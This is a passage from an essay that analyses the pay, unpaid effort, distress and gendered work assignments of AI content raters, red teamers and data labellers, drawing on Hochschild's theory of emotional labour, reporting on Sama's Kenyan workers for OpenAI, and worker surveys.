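| Hochschild's test | Rater | Red teamer playing a malicious part | Chat worker performing intimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the public | No. Reads outputs, and sometimes users' messages, unseen | No. Talks to a model | Yes, by text |
| Producing a feeling in another person | No. Produces a score | No. Produces a harmful output and a record of it | Yes. The user should feel wanted |
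| Employer control over feelings | Weak. The rules cover scores and speed | Weak. The project sets the target, and the red teamer works out the part | Strong. Assigned personas, monitored chats, no refusals |

People move between the columns. Asia, for example, labelled data at Sama and also did chat work. The same person can therefore do emotional labour in one job but not in another in the same industry.

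### A looser use of the term

Researchers who study online moderation often use the term emotional labour without applying any of these tests. Steiger and colleagues use it in their subtitle and two section headings but don't define it or cite Hochschild. In the section on commercial moderators, they use it for the distress of seeing violent and abusive material, which quotas and accuracy targets make worse. Two of the five authors work for TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, but nothing suggests that they meant to play the problem down.

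Steiger and colleagues' review distinguishes volunteer from commercial moderators but uses the term emotional labour for both. Volunteers on a site such as Reddit are unpaid, but they may be members of the community, known to users who hold them responsible for decisions. Commercial moderators are paid but often work through a queue and never interact with a user. Hochschild's definition requires both a wage and contact with the public, so neither group fits it completely.

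Some research on data annotation also uses "emotional labour" to mean a burden. For *Activating the Annotator* (2026), researchers paid people 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour to label content designed to be plausibly hateful. They also invited participants to talk about being marginalised, and several described discrimination, religious hostility or insecure immigration status. The researchers conclude that anyone doing this on a large scale should treat emotional labour as a burden on workers. The advice is sensible, but Hochschild defines emotional labour as something an employer buys.

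Hochschild has objected to a different stretching of her term. Quartz reported that in 2018 she told Julie Beck of *The Atlantic* she was "horrified" at how people were applying it to remembering birthdays, planning a perfect Christmas or picking up the laundry. She called this use "very blurry and over-applied", and said that people can't have an important conversation using muddy ideas. She also complained that it ignored social class. When one writer described calling the maid to clean the bathtub as a burden, Hochschild pointed out that there are many more maids than people who are tired of calling them.

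The press had changed the meaning of emotional labour. Stulikova and Dawson (2022), in *Stretching the Double Hermeneutic*, analysed 41 articles from 22 publications between 2015 and 2020. The articles' writers discussed it almost entirely as a problem of women's private lives, and many used the term to mean running a household. Stulikova and Dawson think that Hochschild's Marxist argument about selling one's feelings to an employer was lost as the meaning changed. They selected only articles that departed from her definition, so their sample shows how the meaning shifted but not how often.

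Not everyone sees this as a loss. Quartz's *The definition of “emotional labor” has changed. Don’t fight it* quotes the lexicographer Jane Solomon, who says that once a coinage spreads, no single person can control how its meaning grows. That is true of ordinary speech, but it is less helpful for working out what a particular job does to people. The household use drops the employer and the moderation use drops the audience, and without either, emotional labour means roughly anything that is emotionally tiring.

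In the interview, Hochschild defined emotional labour as paid work that centrally involves trying to feel the right feeling for the job, in which you are "hired and monitored for your capacity to manage and produce a feeling", as the blog Xenogothic (2018) quotes her. This version doesn't mention the public, and a rater who tries to stay calm enough to score fairly is arguably trying to feel the right feeling. But vendors mostly hire raters for their languages, knowledge or judgement, and monitor their accuracy and speed. If vendors began choosing raters for their ability to stay composed, rating might meet this definition. Steiger and colleagues mention that Facebook researchers have recommended screening applicants for moderation jobs for suitability, which could easily become selection for composure.

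She also told Beck that "managing anxiety associated with obligatory chores is emotional labor". That work is unpaid and need not be visible to anyone else. Taken literally, her remark would cover every rater who has had to steady themselves before opening the next item, along with most people who do ordinary chores. It contradicts the definition she had just given and reads as a concession in conversation. The book is the better guide, and by its definition the ordinary rater does emotion work in paid hours, not emotional labour.

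### What follows for raters' welfare

If a rater's work fails Hochschild's tests for emotional labour, that doesn't make the rater any less distressed. Hochschild's account of the steelworker's "terrible burden" makes clear that she was classifying kinds of work, not ranking them by how much they hurt. The classification affects what kind of harm to expect and the best argument for preventing it.

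Raters don't have to smile, so they don't run the flight attendant's risk of becoming estranged from their own smiles. Hochschild remarks on page 189 that a commissary worker can feel free to hate packing the three-hundredth cup of jello onto a lunch tray, and a rater can likewise swear at the screen. This freedom may do some good. Xenogothic describes its writer's girlfriend coming home in tears from the cosmetics chain LUSH, where managers enforced beaming enthusiasm. She recovered after moving to IKEA, where the work was physically harder but staff could be grumpy with customers. This is a single anecdote, and neither job required her to read death threats. The danger for raters comes more from the material and the effort of continuing to read it, so limits on what they see and for how long would address it more directly than any change in how they must behave.

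The answer also affects what raters can demand. Hochschild notes in the 2012 preface that labour unions took up emotional labour as a cause of burnout that deserves financial compensation. A flight attendants' union can argue that the airline sells its members' warmth and ought to pay for it. Raters can't easily argue this, because no customer is buying their composure. The workplace safety argument that Pendse and colleagues make on behalf of red teamers suits raters better, because it doesn't require them to show that their work produces a feeling in anyone else. Employers give firefighters protective gear and laboratory staff chemical-resistant suits, and Pendse and colleagues think mental health support should be treated the same way where the main hazard is psychological.

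Having no audience makes raters worse off in one respect. When a flight attendant can no longer stay cheerful, passengers complain and a supervisor finds out. A rater can be badly shaken and still enter the right scores, in which case the vendor has no reason to notice.

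## What does the wage pay for, and does it price the distress?

A rater's distress may not show in the scores, and a vendor is unlikely to pay for what it doesn't record. In her 2012 preface, Hochschild gives an example of unrecorded effort. After Boston's Beth Israel Hospital merged with another hospital and laid off staff, nurses still listened to patients' stories and patted their arms. None of this appeared on the medical charts, and one observer remarked that anything missing from the charts might as well not have happened.

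### What a rater might be selling

The simplest thing a rater could sell is time, measured in hours at a desk or logged in to a platform. A vendor could instead buy judgements, paying a fixed sum for the score of 3, the tick beside "intimidation" and the note about the walk home. Asia's chat job paid this way, at $0.05 a message.

The rater's own reaction, such as the chill that reveals the harm in the letter to the neighbour, is also valuable to the developer, who is using the rater as a measuring instrument. Tea companies employ tasters for much the same reason, although raters cannot get rid of what they have read as easily as tasters can spit out tea.

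The rater also has to stay composed enough to open the next item. Hochschild describes a similar effort among women at a clinic in Anand, India, who carried babies for foreign couples. Their doctor told them to think of their wombs as carriers, and one woman kept reminding herself of her own children so that she wouldn't grow attached to the baby. The couples were paying for a child, and Hochschild mentions no separate payment for the detachment the women needed to go through with it.

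Composure and sensitivity conflict. A rater who has stopped reacting can easily stay calm but may begin to miss lines like the one about the daughter. If the vendor pays for speed and accuracy, the numb rater may earn more than the sensitive one until a reviewer happens to catch the misses.

### The Sama contract

The best-documented prices come from work that Sama's Kenyan staff did for OpenAI from November 2021. They labelled passages of text, much of it apparently taken from the internet, so that OpenAI could build a filter for toxic language. They were not rating a chatbot's answers, but like raters, they read vile text and decided which category it belonged in.

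Billy Perrigo broke the story in Time with *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), which drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the workers. MobileSyrup, citing the same investigation, reported that OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total and agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. CBS News later saw documents listing the same figure as a rate per worker.

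The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023) reports that most of them received $170 a month plus a bonus of up to $70, and could earn commission for accuracy and speed. The most junior, on nine-hour shifts, made at least $1.32 an hour after tax, or $1.44 if they beat all their targets. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* quotes a Time article that describes the $70 as a bonus for explicit content.

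OpenAI therefore paid for hours of work. Its spokesperson said that it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. Sama did set a daily quota, which three workers told Time was 150 to 250 passages and Sama said was 70. Of the reported terms, the commission for accuracy comes closest to paying for the worker as an instrument. None of them refers to staying composed, although the explicit-content bonus could be read as covering it.

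The table shows how much of OpenAI's hourly rate reached the worker. The reports don't give the number of working days, so the table spreads the bonus over 22 nine-hour shifts a month, or 198 hours. With 26 shifts, the bonus would be about $0.30 an hour.

| Payment to the worker | Per hour | Share of $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest take-home pay | $1.32 | 10.6% |
| Junior worker who beat every target | $1.44 | 11.5% |
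| Highest take-home pay | $2.00 | 16.0% |
| Explicit-content bonus, paid in full | about $0.35 | 2.8% |

The first three rows show total pay, including the bonus. At the lowest pay rate, OpenAI's payment for one hour of work covered a worker's take-home pay for the whole nine-hour shift, with 62 cents left over. The rest wasn't all profit, because the worker's figure is after tax and Sama told Time that OpenAI's rate also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, team leaders and quality analysts. Time's reporting doesn't establish how much Sama kept.

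The bonus added 41% to a basic salary of $170, but it came to about 4.5 cents a passage by Sama's own count of 70 passages a day, and a little over one cent at 250 a day. Some of those passages described child sexual abuse or torture in detail.

Sama disputed the criticism of its pay, telling Quartz that it paid between 26,600 and 40,000 shillings a month ($210 to $323), more than double Kenya's minimum wage. Spread over 198 hours, that is $1.06 to $1.63 an hour, which is broadly consistent with Time's figures. Kenya had no single minimum wage, and the minimum for a Nairobi receptionist was $1.52 an hour. Sama added that a comparable American wage would be $30 to $45 an hour, about 28 times its own pay. Prices in Kenya are lower than in the United States, but the difference is much smaller than that.

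Even so, the workers had reasons to want the job. Windows Central described $1.32 an hour as fairly decent pay in Kenya, around what a secretary or school teacher earned, and one employee told Time that the project was "a way to provide for our families". Sama pulled out in February 2022 and delivered its last batch of labels in March, eight months early. It moved most of the roughly three dozen workers to lower-paid projects without the bonus, and the others lost their jobs.

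### What has happened to such contracts since

Sama had some room to raise wages. In 2022, two weeks after an earlier Time investigation into its Facebook moderators, it promised them another 20,000 shillings ($176) a month. This raised the lowest pay from about $1.50 to about $2.20 an hour, according to Time's *Facebook content moderators in Kenya to receive pay rise*. This evidence concerns content moderators, but they had the same employer in the same city as the AI raters. The raise came after publicity, while the posts they reviewed were presumably no worse than before the investigation.

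In January 2023 Sama announced that it would give up all sensitive work, including a $3.9 million moderation contract with Facebook, and focus on labelling images for computer vision. That work can also expose people to distressing images. The AI Incident Database's entry on the OpenAI project, *Incident 450*, links to a February 2026 case in which Meta's smart glasses reportedly sent intimate images to reviewers at Sama. Meta then ended its contract, and more than 1,000 Kenyan workers lost their jobs, according to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta*.

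Fairwork (2025), a project that scores companies on working conditions, reports that in August 2025 Sama raised its salary floor in Kenya to 30,805 shillings a month, or $238.40. In dollars, that is almost exactly what a worker on the OpenAI project earned with the full bonus. In shillings it is about 13% more, because the shilling has fallen against the dollar, though nearly four years of inflation have reduced what the increase buys. The comparison is rough, because one figure may be before tax and the other after it, but it suggests that a Sama employee who labels street scenes today earns about as much as one who labelled descriptions of torture in 2021.

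The new floor may still not be enough to support a family. Sama says it follows the Anker method, a standard way of estimating a living wage, but it leaves out dependants when calculating food costs. Fairwork found that the floor was lower than independent estimates that include dependants, and gave Sama 3 points out of 10. Fairwork's evidence is limited because Sama didn't allow site visits or a survey of all staff, so the researchers interviewed 32 workers found through unions, other contacts and a public call.

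Fairwork also reports that Sama now has an automated system that sets daily targets from the team's average performance. The system is meant to keep targets achievable within normal hours, but when the team gets faster, its target can rise while its monthly pay stays the same, which lowers the pay per label.

Pay elsewhere in 2025 and 2026 varies enormously. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes Kenyan data labellers who look at horrific material for hours on end and often earn just a few dollars a day. On Outlier, tasks include picking out violent or otherwise sensitive responses, which is what a rater of harmful outputs does. According to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, one language specialist in Portugal put Outlier's real rate at around $4 an hour after counting unpaid time, and a worker in the United States put it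 below $5. A few experts who train models earn hundreds of dollars an hour for their knowledge. None of these reports gives a separate rate for disturbing items, so Sama's bonus is unusual in that its amount was published.

### Extra pay for unpleasant work

Economists would expect employers to pay extra for distressing work even without goodwill. If two jobs need the same skills and one is nastier, people will choose the pleasanter one until the other pays more. This extra pay is called a compensating wage differential. Adam Smith described the idea in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), noting that the public executioner, whose job he called the most detestable of all, was paid more for the amount of work he did than any common tradesman.

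Suppose a vendor has one queue of cake recipes and another of violent threats, and pays $10 an hour for either. All three of its raters choose the recipes. Anna would switch to the threats for an extra $1 an hour, Ben for $3 and Chloe for $8. The vendor needs two people on the threats, so it offers an extra $3 an hour. Anna and Ben switch, and Chloe stays with the recipes.

The $3 premium is the amount it takes to persuade Ben, and it is more than Anna asked for. It doesn't measure what either of them will go through. If Anna has nightmares after a month, the premium includes nothing for them, because she didn't foresee them when she named her price. The argument assumes that workers know what they are agreeing to, but someone who has never read such material for a living can hardly know how the eightieth threat of the day will feel months into the job.

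A premium also depends on workers being able to refuse. If the recipe queue is full and the three have no other offers, they will read threats for $10. Fairwork cites World Bank estimates that put youth unemployment in Kenya at 11.9%. That figure counts only people looking for work and leaves out those in poor jobs who want better ones. Kenyan content moderators told AlgorithmWatch how a small drop in productivity could affect their bonuses, shifts and job security. People in that position aren't well placed to hold out for a premium.

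Glomb, Kammeyer-Mueller and Rotundo (2004), in *Emotional labor demands and compensating wage differentials*, tested whether emotionally demanding occupations pay more. They compared occupations, not individual workers, and found that more emotional labour went with higher wages in jobs with high cognitive demands and with lower wages in jobs with low cognitive demands.

Statisticians call this an interaction. It can be written as wage = a + bE + cC + dEC, where E is a job's emotional demands and C its cognitive demands. One more unit of E then changes the wage by b + dC. With invented values of −2 for b and 0.5 for d, an extra unit of emotional demand lowers the wage by $1.50 an hour when C is 1 and raises it by $1 when C is 6.

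If that pattern applies to raters, a lawyer who judges whether a chatbot's advice could help a stalker may get a premium, while a labeller in Nairobi gets no premium, or even a wage penalty. The sharp difference between expert and general pay rates is consistent with this, but a simpler explanation is that lawyers are scarcer. The pattern also may not apply, because Glomb and colleagues were measuring emotional labour, which raters mostly don't do in Hochschild's sense.

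Comparing occupations can also mislead because different kinds of people enter them. *Emotional Labor Demands, Wages and Gender* (Bhave and Glomb, 2009) addresses this by comparing the same people's pay in different jobs. Women who moved to an occupation with higher emotional labour demands saw no statistically significant change in their wages. The study could have missed a small premium, so this is only weak evidence that none exists, but it does not support the idea that the market reliably pays women for emotional effort.

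*Show me The Money!* (2013) found that deep acting went with higher job satisfaction whether or not the employer rewarded performance financially. But a satisfied worker can still be hurt. The finding is also about people who worked up feelings for the job, whereas a rater mostly tries to keep feelings down.

Sama's $70 bonus is a partial counterexample, since 41% of basic pay is a large differential. But the basic pay was very low, and nothing in the reporting suggests that Sama based the bonus on how the material affected people.

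### Does the rater sell composure at all?

A deeper reason the wage doesn't price the distress may be that raters never sell their composure. An airline sells its attendants' warmth to passengers as part of the ticket, but nobody sells a rater's calm to ChatGPT's users.

Marx, from whom Hochschild takes her terms, would have objected to more in her page 7 footnote than its division of use value from exchange value. In his account, workers sell labour power, their capacity to work for an agreed period, rather than labour itself, and the employer then tries to get as much labour out of it as possible. Qin and Cheon (2026) explain in *Labor, Capital, and Machine* that the distinction matters because the employer pays what it costs to keep the worker able to work and takes what the worker produces beyond that, which Marx calls surplus value.

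Sama's arrangements follow this pattern closely. Sama hired people by the month, so it bought their capacity to read and label text, and it used daily targets of 70 or 250 passages to turn that capacity into output. On this account, workers sold their composure as part of a bundle that also included their eyesight and good English. Composure was useful to Sama because upset people label slowly and inconsistently, but it had no exchange value of its own, since Sama paid one wage for the whole bundle.

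This makes Hochschild's contrast imprecise as Marxist economics, but it still distinguishes effort that an employer has hired from effort that nobody has. Her footnote also leaves out that, in Marx's theory, a wage that has to keep workers fit for work must cover whatever they need to recover from the job, just as it covers food and rent. But an employer who can easily replace exhausted people has little reason to pay for their recovery. Marx thought competition from unemployed people held wages down in general, so his theory and the economists' lead to the same conclusion about raters who have no other work available.

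The sociologist Sharon Bolton thinks Hochschild's account of feelings for sale is misleading. According to *Emotional Labour and Identity Work of Men in Caring Roles*, Bolton objects that Hochschild treats feelings as commodities that the organisation prescribes and controls. Bolton argues that this portrays workers as "crippled actors" controlled by management, when in practice they keep a good deal of control over what they feel and show. In *Emotion Management in the Workplace* (2005), she distinguished managing feeling for the employer's profit from managing it out of professional duty, ordinary politeness or kindness. For example, a nurse who sits with a frightened patient after her shift has ended is doing emotional work that the hospital didn't pay for.

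Paul Brook's *In critical defence of 'emotional labour'* (2009) defends Hochschild against Bolton, who holds that emotional labour becomes a commodity only when a company turns it into a commercial service. Brook argues that emotional labour is an aspect of labour power, so workers sell it when they take the job, whatever the product is. He adds that Hochschild never described workers as helpless. She saw the company's takeover of feeling as unstable, and the attendants who gave passengers narrower, quicker smiles during the speed-up support his reading.

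Bolton (2009) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Getting to the heart of the emotional labour process*, where she maintains that the concept needs developing and that her distinctions do this better. She and Brook disagree less than their titles suggest. Both want to analyse emotion at work with the theory that descends from Marx's account of how employers turn labour power into labour. Brook also criticises Hochschild, who he thinks concentrates on harm to individuals and says too little about the limits of management's control.

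Neither Bolton nor Brook was writing about raters, but their dispute applies to rating work. On Bolton's view, a rater's composure is the rater's own because no customer receives it, while on Brook's view the vendor has bought it even though the product is a number. Brook's view fits Sama better. A worker there who couldn't stay composed would have missed the targets, lost commission and perhaps lost the job, so it is hard to call the effort of staying composed private.

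His argument applies too broadly, though. If composure counts as sold because the worker's whole capacity is for sale, then so do a bus driver's patience in traffic and a cleaner's tolerance of smells. The argument proves that the employer has a claim on the effort, but it can't show that anyone set a price for it.

Bolton is more convincing about control. Vendors mostly leave raters to find their own way of coping. The economist Andrew Friedman, whose work Qin and Cheon discuss, used the term "responsible autonomy" for a strategy in which managers give workers some leeway in order to benefit from their adaptability. Raters' control over their own feelings is a rather bleak version of this. They can cope however they like as long as they submit the next score on time, and they suffer the consequences if they can't cope.

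### Pay and injury

Hochschild places the moral problem in the terms of exchange. She writes on page 12 that "the underlying system of recompense", rather than emotional labour itself, raises the question of what that labour costs. By recompense she means more than money. She says exploitation depends on how a society distributes many kinds of profit, including authority, status, honour and well-being.

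Raters do badly on most of that list. They have little say over the rules, and the terms of their jobs seldom suggest much respect for them. As of October 2025, for example, Fairwork found that Sama gave no permanent contracts, even to people who had worked there for several years. If Hochschild is right, better pay, secure jobs and more respect would remove much of what is objectionable about the work.

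The obvious reply is that fair pay doesn't undo an injury. A Sama worker paid the full $12.50 an hour would still have read the same passage about child abuse. The argument on page 12 makes most sense for work like the flight attendant's, which Hochschild considers potentially good. A smile between people who respect each other takes little effort and may please both, so the harm comes largely from the terms on which the airline gets it. If a description of torture harms the reader, it does so through its content. Marx had much the same worry about the boy in the wallpaper factory, who would still have been an instrument on a better wage.

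Money still affects the injury, however. A rater who earns enough in four hours doesn't have to read for nine, and one with savings can turn down a project or leave. Low pay removes those choices, so it can expose people to more of the material than they would otherwise accept.

A premium for the worst material can also attract the people who most need the money and give them a reason to stay when they would otherwise have stopped. This is a problem for hazard pay as a remedy, and it arose at Sama. When the OpenAI project ended, workers who moved to other projects no longer had to read about torture, but they lost up to $70 from a monthly income of about $240.

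## Which part of a paid rater's emotional effort goes unpaid?

Sama paid its staff by the month, so a labeller who needed five minutes to recover from a passage about child abuse could take them on paid time if the daily target allowed it. Many raters elsewhere are paid only while a task is open on their screen, so the time they spend recovering from one item or preparing for the next is unpaid.

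### Hours that the vendor doesn't count

The best figures on unpaid time come from the United States. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025) reports a survey of 160 data workers, and interviews with 15 of them, conducted between April and July 2025. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, produced the report with the advocacy organisation TechEquity and published it that September. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Their jobs ranged from rating search results to evaluating chatbots, so they didn't all rate harmful outputs, but 70% said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content.

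Their median pay was $15 an hour and their median paid week was 29 hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received any pay for this time. Over half earned nothing for the tests they had to take to qualify for work. Training was unpaid for 26% overall and for 56% of independent contractors.

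A worker on the median wage and hours earns $435 a week. With eight hours of unpaid waiting, that worker would put in 37 hours a week at an effective $11.76 an hour, below the $13.75 minimum wage that a rater in Missouri mentioned to the researchers. Only 22 respondents had ever worked out their effective rate, and 16 of them believed it had been below the minimum wage for some period.

These figures probably overrepresent dissatisfied workers. The union tested the questionnaire on its own members, then circulated it on social media and through worker networks. The introduction to TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* listed supporting worker organisations as one aim. The results are also inconsistent in places, with the share of independent contractors given as both 19% and 23%. Still, the survey is good evidence that unpaid waiting and testing are common, even if the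 industry-wide percentages would be different.

Most of this is ordinary unpaid work, and waiting at an empty queue involves little emotion apart from boredom. But most respondents (85%) said that their employers expected them to be on call when there were no tasks. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, described leaving the computer on overnight and starting work at 3 a.m. when well-paid jobs appeared. Someone who has just read something horrible can't easily go for a walk if the next batch may come and go within ten minutes.

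### Getting over one item before the next

Vendors often assign each task an average estimated time. Of the 69% of respondents who had to meet these times, more than half said they were often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a worker who spent ten minutes on a five-minute task was paid for five. On some Outlier projects, according to a former worker, a task expires at its time limit and the worker is paid nothing for it. The former worker gave the example of having two hours to make a model produce a forbidden answer and being paid nothing if they failed.

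Suppose a rater on $15 an hour is paid for five minutes to score a chatbot's reply that encourages someone to kill themselves. Reading and scoring it takes the full five minutes and earns $1.25. If the rater then needs two unpaid minutes away from the screen before opening the next item, the real rate falls to $10.71 an hour. Twenty such pauses in a day would take 40 minutes and cost the rater $10. Under these terms, the raters most affected by the material lose the most pay, though perhaps nobody intended this.

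Few of the respondents' employers paid for recovery. 62% of respondents said their employer provided no mental health support, 22% had access to therapy by phone or video, and 11% had paid "wellness time". Only 1% had a cap on the time they spent on sensitive content. A contractor on Google projects described queues that included mutilation, suicide and child sexual abuse. Nobody debriefed the workers afterwards, and they had to ask a team leader for permission to leave a task.

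When the researchers asked what benefits workers would like, 63% chose paid wellness time, 51% better health insurance and 35% the right to opt out of sensitive content. Respondents could choose several benefits, and some may rarely see such content, but more of them chose paid time to recover than the right to refuse the material.

Many respondents liked the job in other ways and wanted to stay if the pay and conditions improved. They valued working from home at hours they could fit around illness or childcare, and 34% reported a disability. One contractor had caught Covid three times while working on a campus and felt that going back wasn't worth the risk. Several had made friends with colleagues they knew only online. Working from home also lets a rater lie down after a bad item without asking anyone, but that break is unpaid.

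Office staff may not have even that freedom. The evidence is about content moderators, who made up 78 of the 81 African workers Pidoux and colleagues surveyed. One moderator described nine-hour days with breaks of no more than five minutes, while a manager who also worked nine hours had breaks totalling an hour. Of those who answered, 44% had contracts requiring more than eight hours a day, but 61% worked that long. The extra hours took up evening time they might have used to recover.

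### Looking after colleagues

Where the employer offers no support, workers sometimes support each other. *Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with testers, including company red teamers, engineers who did red teaming on top of their main job, and university researchers. This group is broader than raters, but all 17 had handled harmful AI-generated content themselves.

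Most of the interviewees' companies provided no formal psychological support. A 22-year-old red teamer at an outsourcing firm said the company might give some guidance in meetings, but staff were responsible for "maintaining our own mental health". Colleagues comforted each other informally or kept quiet. One interviewee felt partly to blame for the harm to colleagues' mental health, and said everyone just tried to stay strong.

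Comforting a colleague is the kind of gift that Hochschild describes between friends. A friend offering comfort has usually had a better day than the person receiving it, but in a red team of six, the person giving comfort has probably been reading the same material. They may have to hear about the worst item in someone else's queue while keeping quiet about their own.

Salaried staff at least have these conversations on paid time, but a platform rater who spends ten minutes calming a colleague loses ten minutes' pay. Some workers have tried to organise this kind of care. Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers study their own workplaces, includes a mental health programme by Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, a clinical psychologist and former content moderator.

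### Why the pornography went to women

*Organization Matters* also describes how one company's most unpleasant material ended up with its female staff. The account comes mainly from a 27-year-old woman who worked as a red teamer in e-commerce. When she joined, most of her team were men. The colleague who had recommended her for the job had already resigned. He told her that looking at AI-generated pornography had affected his sex life. A manager also thought the work could damage men's physical health.

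Men who were uncomfortable with the work moved to other duties or left. Managers saw women as more "stable" and less likely to quit, and gradually assigned all the pornography testing to women. The interviewee added that it felt slightly awkward when a man presented such material to the team, and much more normal when a woman did.

Only two of the 17 interviewees were women, and part of this story is second-hand, so it shows how such a division of work can arise but not how common it is. The researchers link it to earlier work by Widder and colleagues, who found that technology companies treated AI ethics as a low-status chore and often gave it to women or other underrepresented staff.

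In her chapter on gender and status, Hochschild argues that women do different emotional work from men because they have less independent access to money, power and authority. For example, they have a weaker "status shield" against other people's anger (p. 163). Passengers were ruder to female flight attendants than to male ones, and the men often had to step in.

Hochschild also quotes H. E. Dale's account of what a senior British civil servant called the "doctrine of feelings" (p. 172). Under this doctrine, if the public interest required removing a junior clerk, nobody needed to consider the clerk's feelings, but a permanent secretary's feelings were a principal element in the decision. She says that working women are to working men as junior clerks are to permanent secretaries.

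The Chinese managers applied something close to this doctrine. They treated a man's discomfort as a reason to change his duties, but the women's discomfort, if anyone asked about it, didn't stop them from giving women the work. On the aircraft, by contrast, men dealt with the worst passengers on the women's behalf.

Hochschild's idea of a status shield doesn't fit perfectly here, though. She meant protection from people who take out their frustration on someone weaker, and a generated image doesn't express anyone's frustration. The women in this team seem instead to have lacked a say in who did what.

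The word "stable" also reverses the stereotype Hochschild usually describes. The female politicians she cites complained that people took their anger as a sign of instability, whereas these managers thought women were unusually steady. Both beliefs make it easy to ignore a woman's feelings, because people assume she is always upset or never upset.

Hochschild argues that emotional effort goes unnoticed because people have long mistaken women's skill at managing feeling for part of their nature (p. 167). She adds that the more natural a woman seems at it, the less it looks like work (p. 169). She borrows the social critic Ivan Illich's term "shadow labor" for this unseen effort, which, like housework, doesn't quite count as labour but lets other things get done. A manager who thinks women are calm by temperament won't see any effort in their calm, or any reason to pay for it.

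A less flattering explanation for the managers' choice is that the women may have been less likely to quit because they had fewer other jobs to go to. In that case, "stable" described their job prospects, not their state of mind. Low status has a similar effect even when gender is not a factor. In one government project in the study, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted entirely of four part-time interns.

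### Silence at home

Many people get over a bad day at work partly by telling someone about it, but Asia's non-disclosure agreement kept him from telling his wife what his job was. Such agreements are common in data work. Pidoux and colleagues heard from 63 workers, nearly all of them moderators, about the problems they faced. Of these, 42 named strict confidentiality agreements and 52 named fear of reprisal for speaking up. Koebler reports that Kenya's Data Labelers Association, whose members train and moderate AI models, is campaigning to end "draconian" agreements.

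Employers sometimes act on these agreements. After Renso Bajala, who used to work for an outsourcing firm in the Philippines, described the job to the publication Rest of World, his employer accused him of breaking his agreement, according to the Indian news site BehanBox.

Bajala spoke to a journalist, which is different from talking to family. An agreement that protects a client's name and unreleased products might still allow a rater to say, "I read something awful today." But raters who fear for their jobs and can't afford a lawyer may well assume it forbids any talk about the work.

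This becomes an extra task at home. Suppose the rater who scored the letter about the neighbour's daughter goes home that evening and finds that their own daughter is ten minutes late from school. The rater is short-tempered at dinner, and their partner asks what is wrong. The truthful answer would involve the letter, so the rater blames a headache and then has to act as if they have one. This is surface acting, and the rater has to do it at home because someone there notices their feelings, which nobody did at work.

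This rater can't have the kind of dinner conversation Hochschild describes, in which a family talks about a parent's encounter with an irate customer and learns what to expect of the world outside (p. 160). On the next page she says that the home is "no longer a sanctuary from abuses of the profit motive". She was thinking of kitchenware sales parties in people's living rooms, but remote work has made her remark more literally true. One internet safety evaluator at Telus told the American researchers that she works from home while her small daughter plays and naps.

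Confidentiality agreements can't be the only reason for this silence. Many raters wouldn't want to describe child abuse to their partners even if they were free to, and some are probably ashamed of having read it. One American worker who was losing relationships with "people I really care about" blamed the work, existing problems and an employer whose support consisted of emails with an animated character, but didn't list a confidentiality agreement among the causes.

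Raters may also have to hide their distress from their employers. A Texan with complex post-traumatic stress disorder who worked for the contractor Digitive said that sensitive content usually caused several problems, but the worst was having to keep quiet and carry on for fear of losing the job. Confidentiality agreements can also make it harder to leave. Another Digitive worker complained that these agreements prevent people from describing their experience in enough detail on a résumé.

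### Is this effort emotion work?

For Hochschild, emotion work is private and has use value, and the rater's unpaid efforts fit that description to different degrees.

| Unpaid effort | Who benefits most directly | Emotion work in Hochschild's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Training, tests and waiting for tasks | The vendor | No. It is unpaid labour, with little feeling to manage |
| Calming down between items | The rater and the vendor | Partly. The rater manages a feeling, but during work and for the sake of the next score |
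| Comforting a colleague | The colleague | Mostly. It is a gift, though a shared job is the reason for it |
| Staying composed at home | The rater and the family | Yes |

The last row is the clearest case. The effort takes place in private, and everyone at the table benefits from a peaceful dinner. It is not emotional labour, because nobody pays for it.

But the peaceful dinner also helps the vendor, because a rater who calms down and sleeps can read threats again the next morning. The rater didn't sell that composure in the evening, but it restored the capacity to work that they sell the next day.

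By Marx's reasoning, the wage should cover this recovery, but a vendor that can easily replace its raters has little reason to pay enough for it. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from the German development agency, says that many data workers have short-term or very small contracts, often with no written terms, and that companies design their subcontracting to push risk onto others.

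The rater's evening does not count as work for the vendor merely because the vendor benefits from it. Breakfast, friendship and sleep also send people back to work in better condition, and if that made them labour, Hochschild would have no private life left to distinguish from work. A more useful test is whether the job created the need. Everyone has to sleep, but the rater wouldn't have needed to invent a headache after a day of rating harmless outputs.

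By this test, the effort can be emotion work and still be a cost of the job. Hochschild makes a similar argument about women who constantly adapt to others at home: recognising this as shadow labour points to "a hidden cost for which some recompense is due" (p. 170). She meant what men owe women, so applying her point to vendors stretches it, but the reasoning doesn't depend on anyone having bought the effort. The 11% of American respondents with paid wellness time show that an employer can pay for at least some of this effort.

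This also differs from transmutation, because Delta wrote private ways of managing feeling into a manual, while most vendors rely on raters' own methods without prescribing any. That is cheaper for the vendor and leaves raters with no manual to complain about.

A rater's partner who notices the bad mood and takes over the children's bedtime is in much the same position as a miner's wife before collieries built baths at the pithead. Miners then washed at home, often in water that their wives had heated. The miner and his family wanted him clean for their own sakes, but the dirt came from the mine, and the colliery didn't pay for the hot water.

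## What about people who screen harmful outputs for no wage at all?

The raters described so far are paid for at least part of their work. Other people provoke or screen harmful outputs without pay, some for an hour at a public event and others for a second or two when they click a button under a chatbot's answer.

### Public red-teaming events

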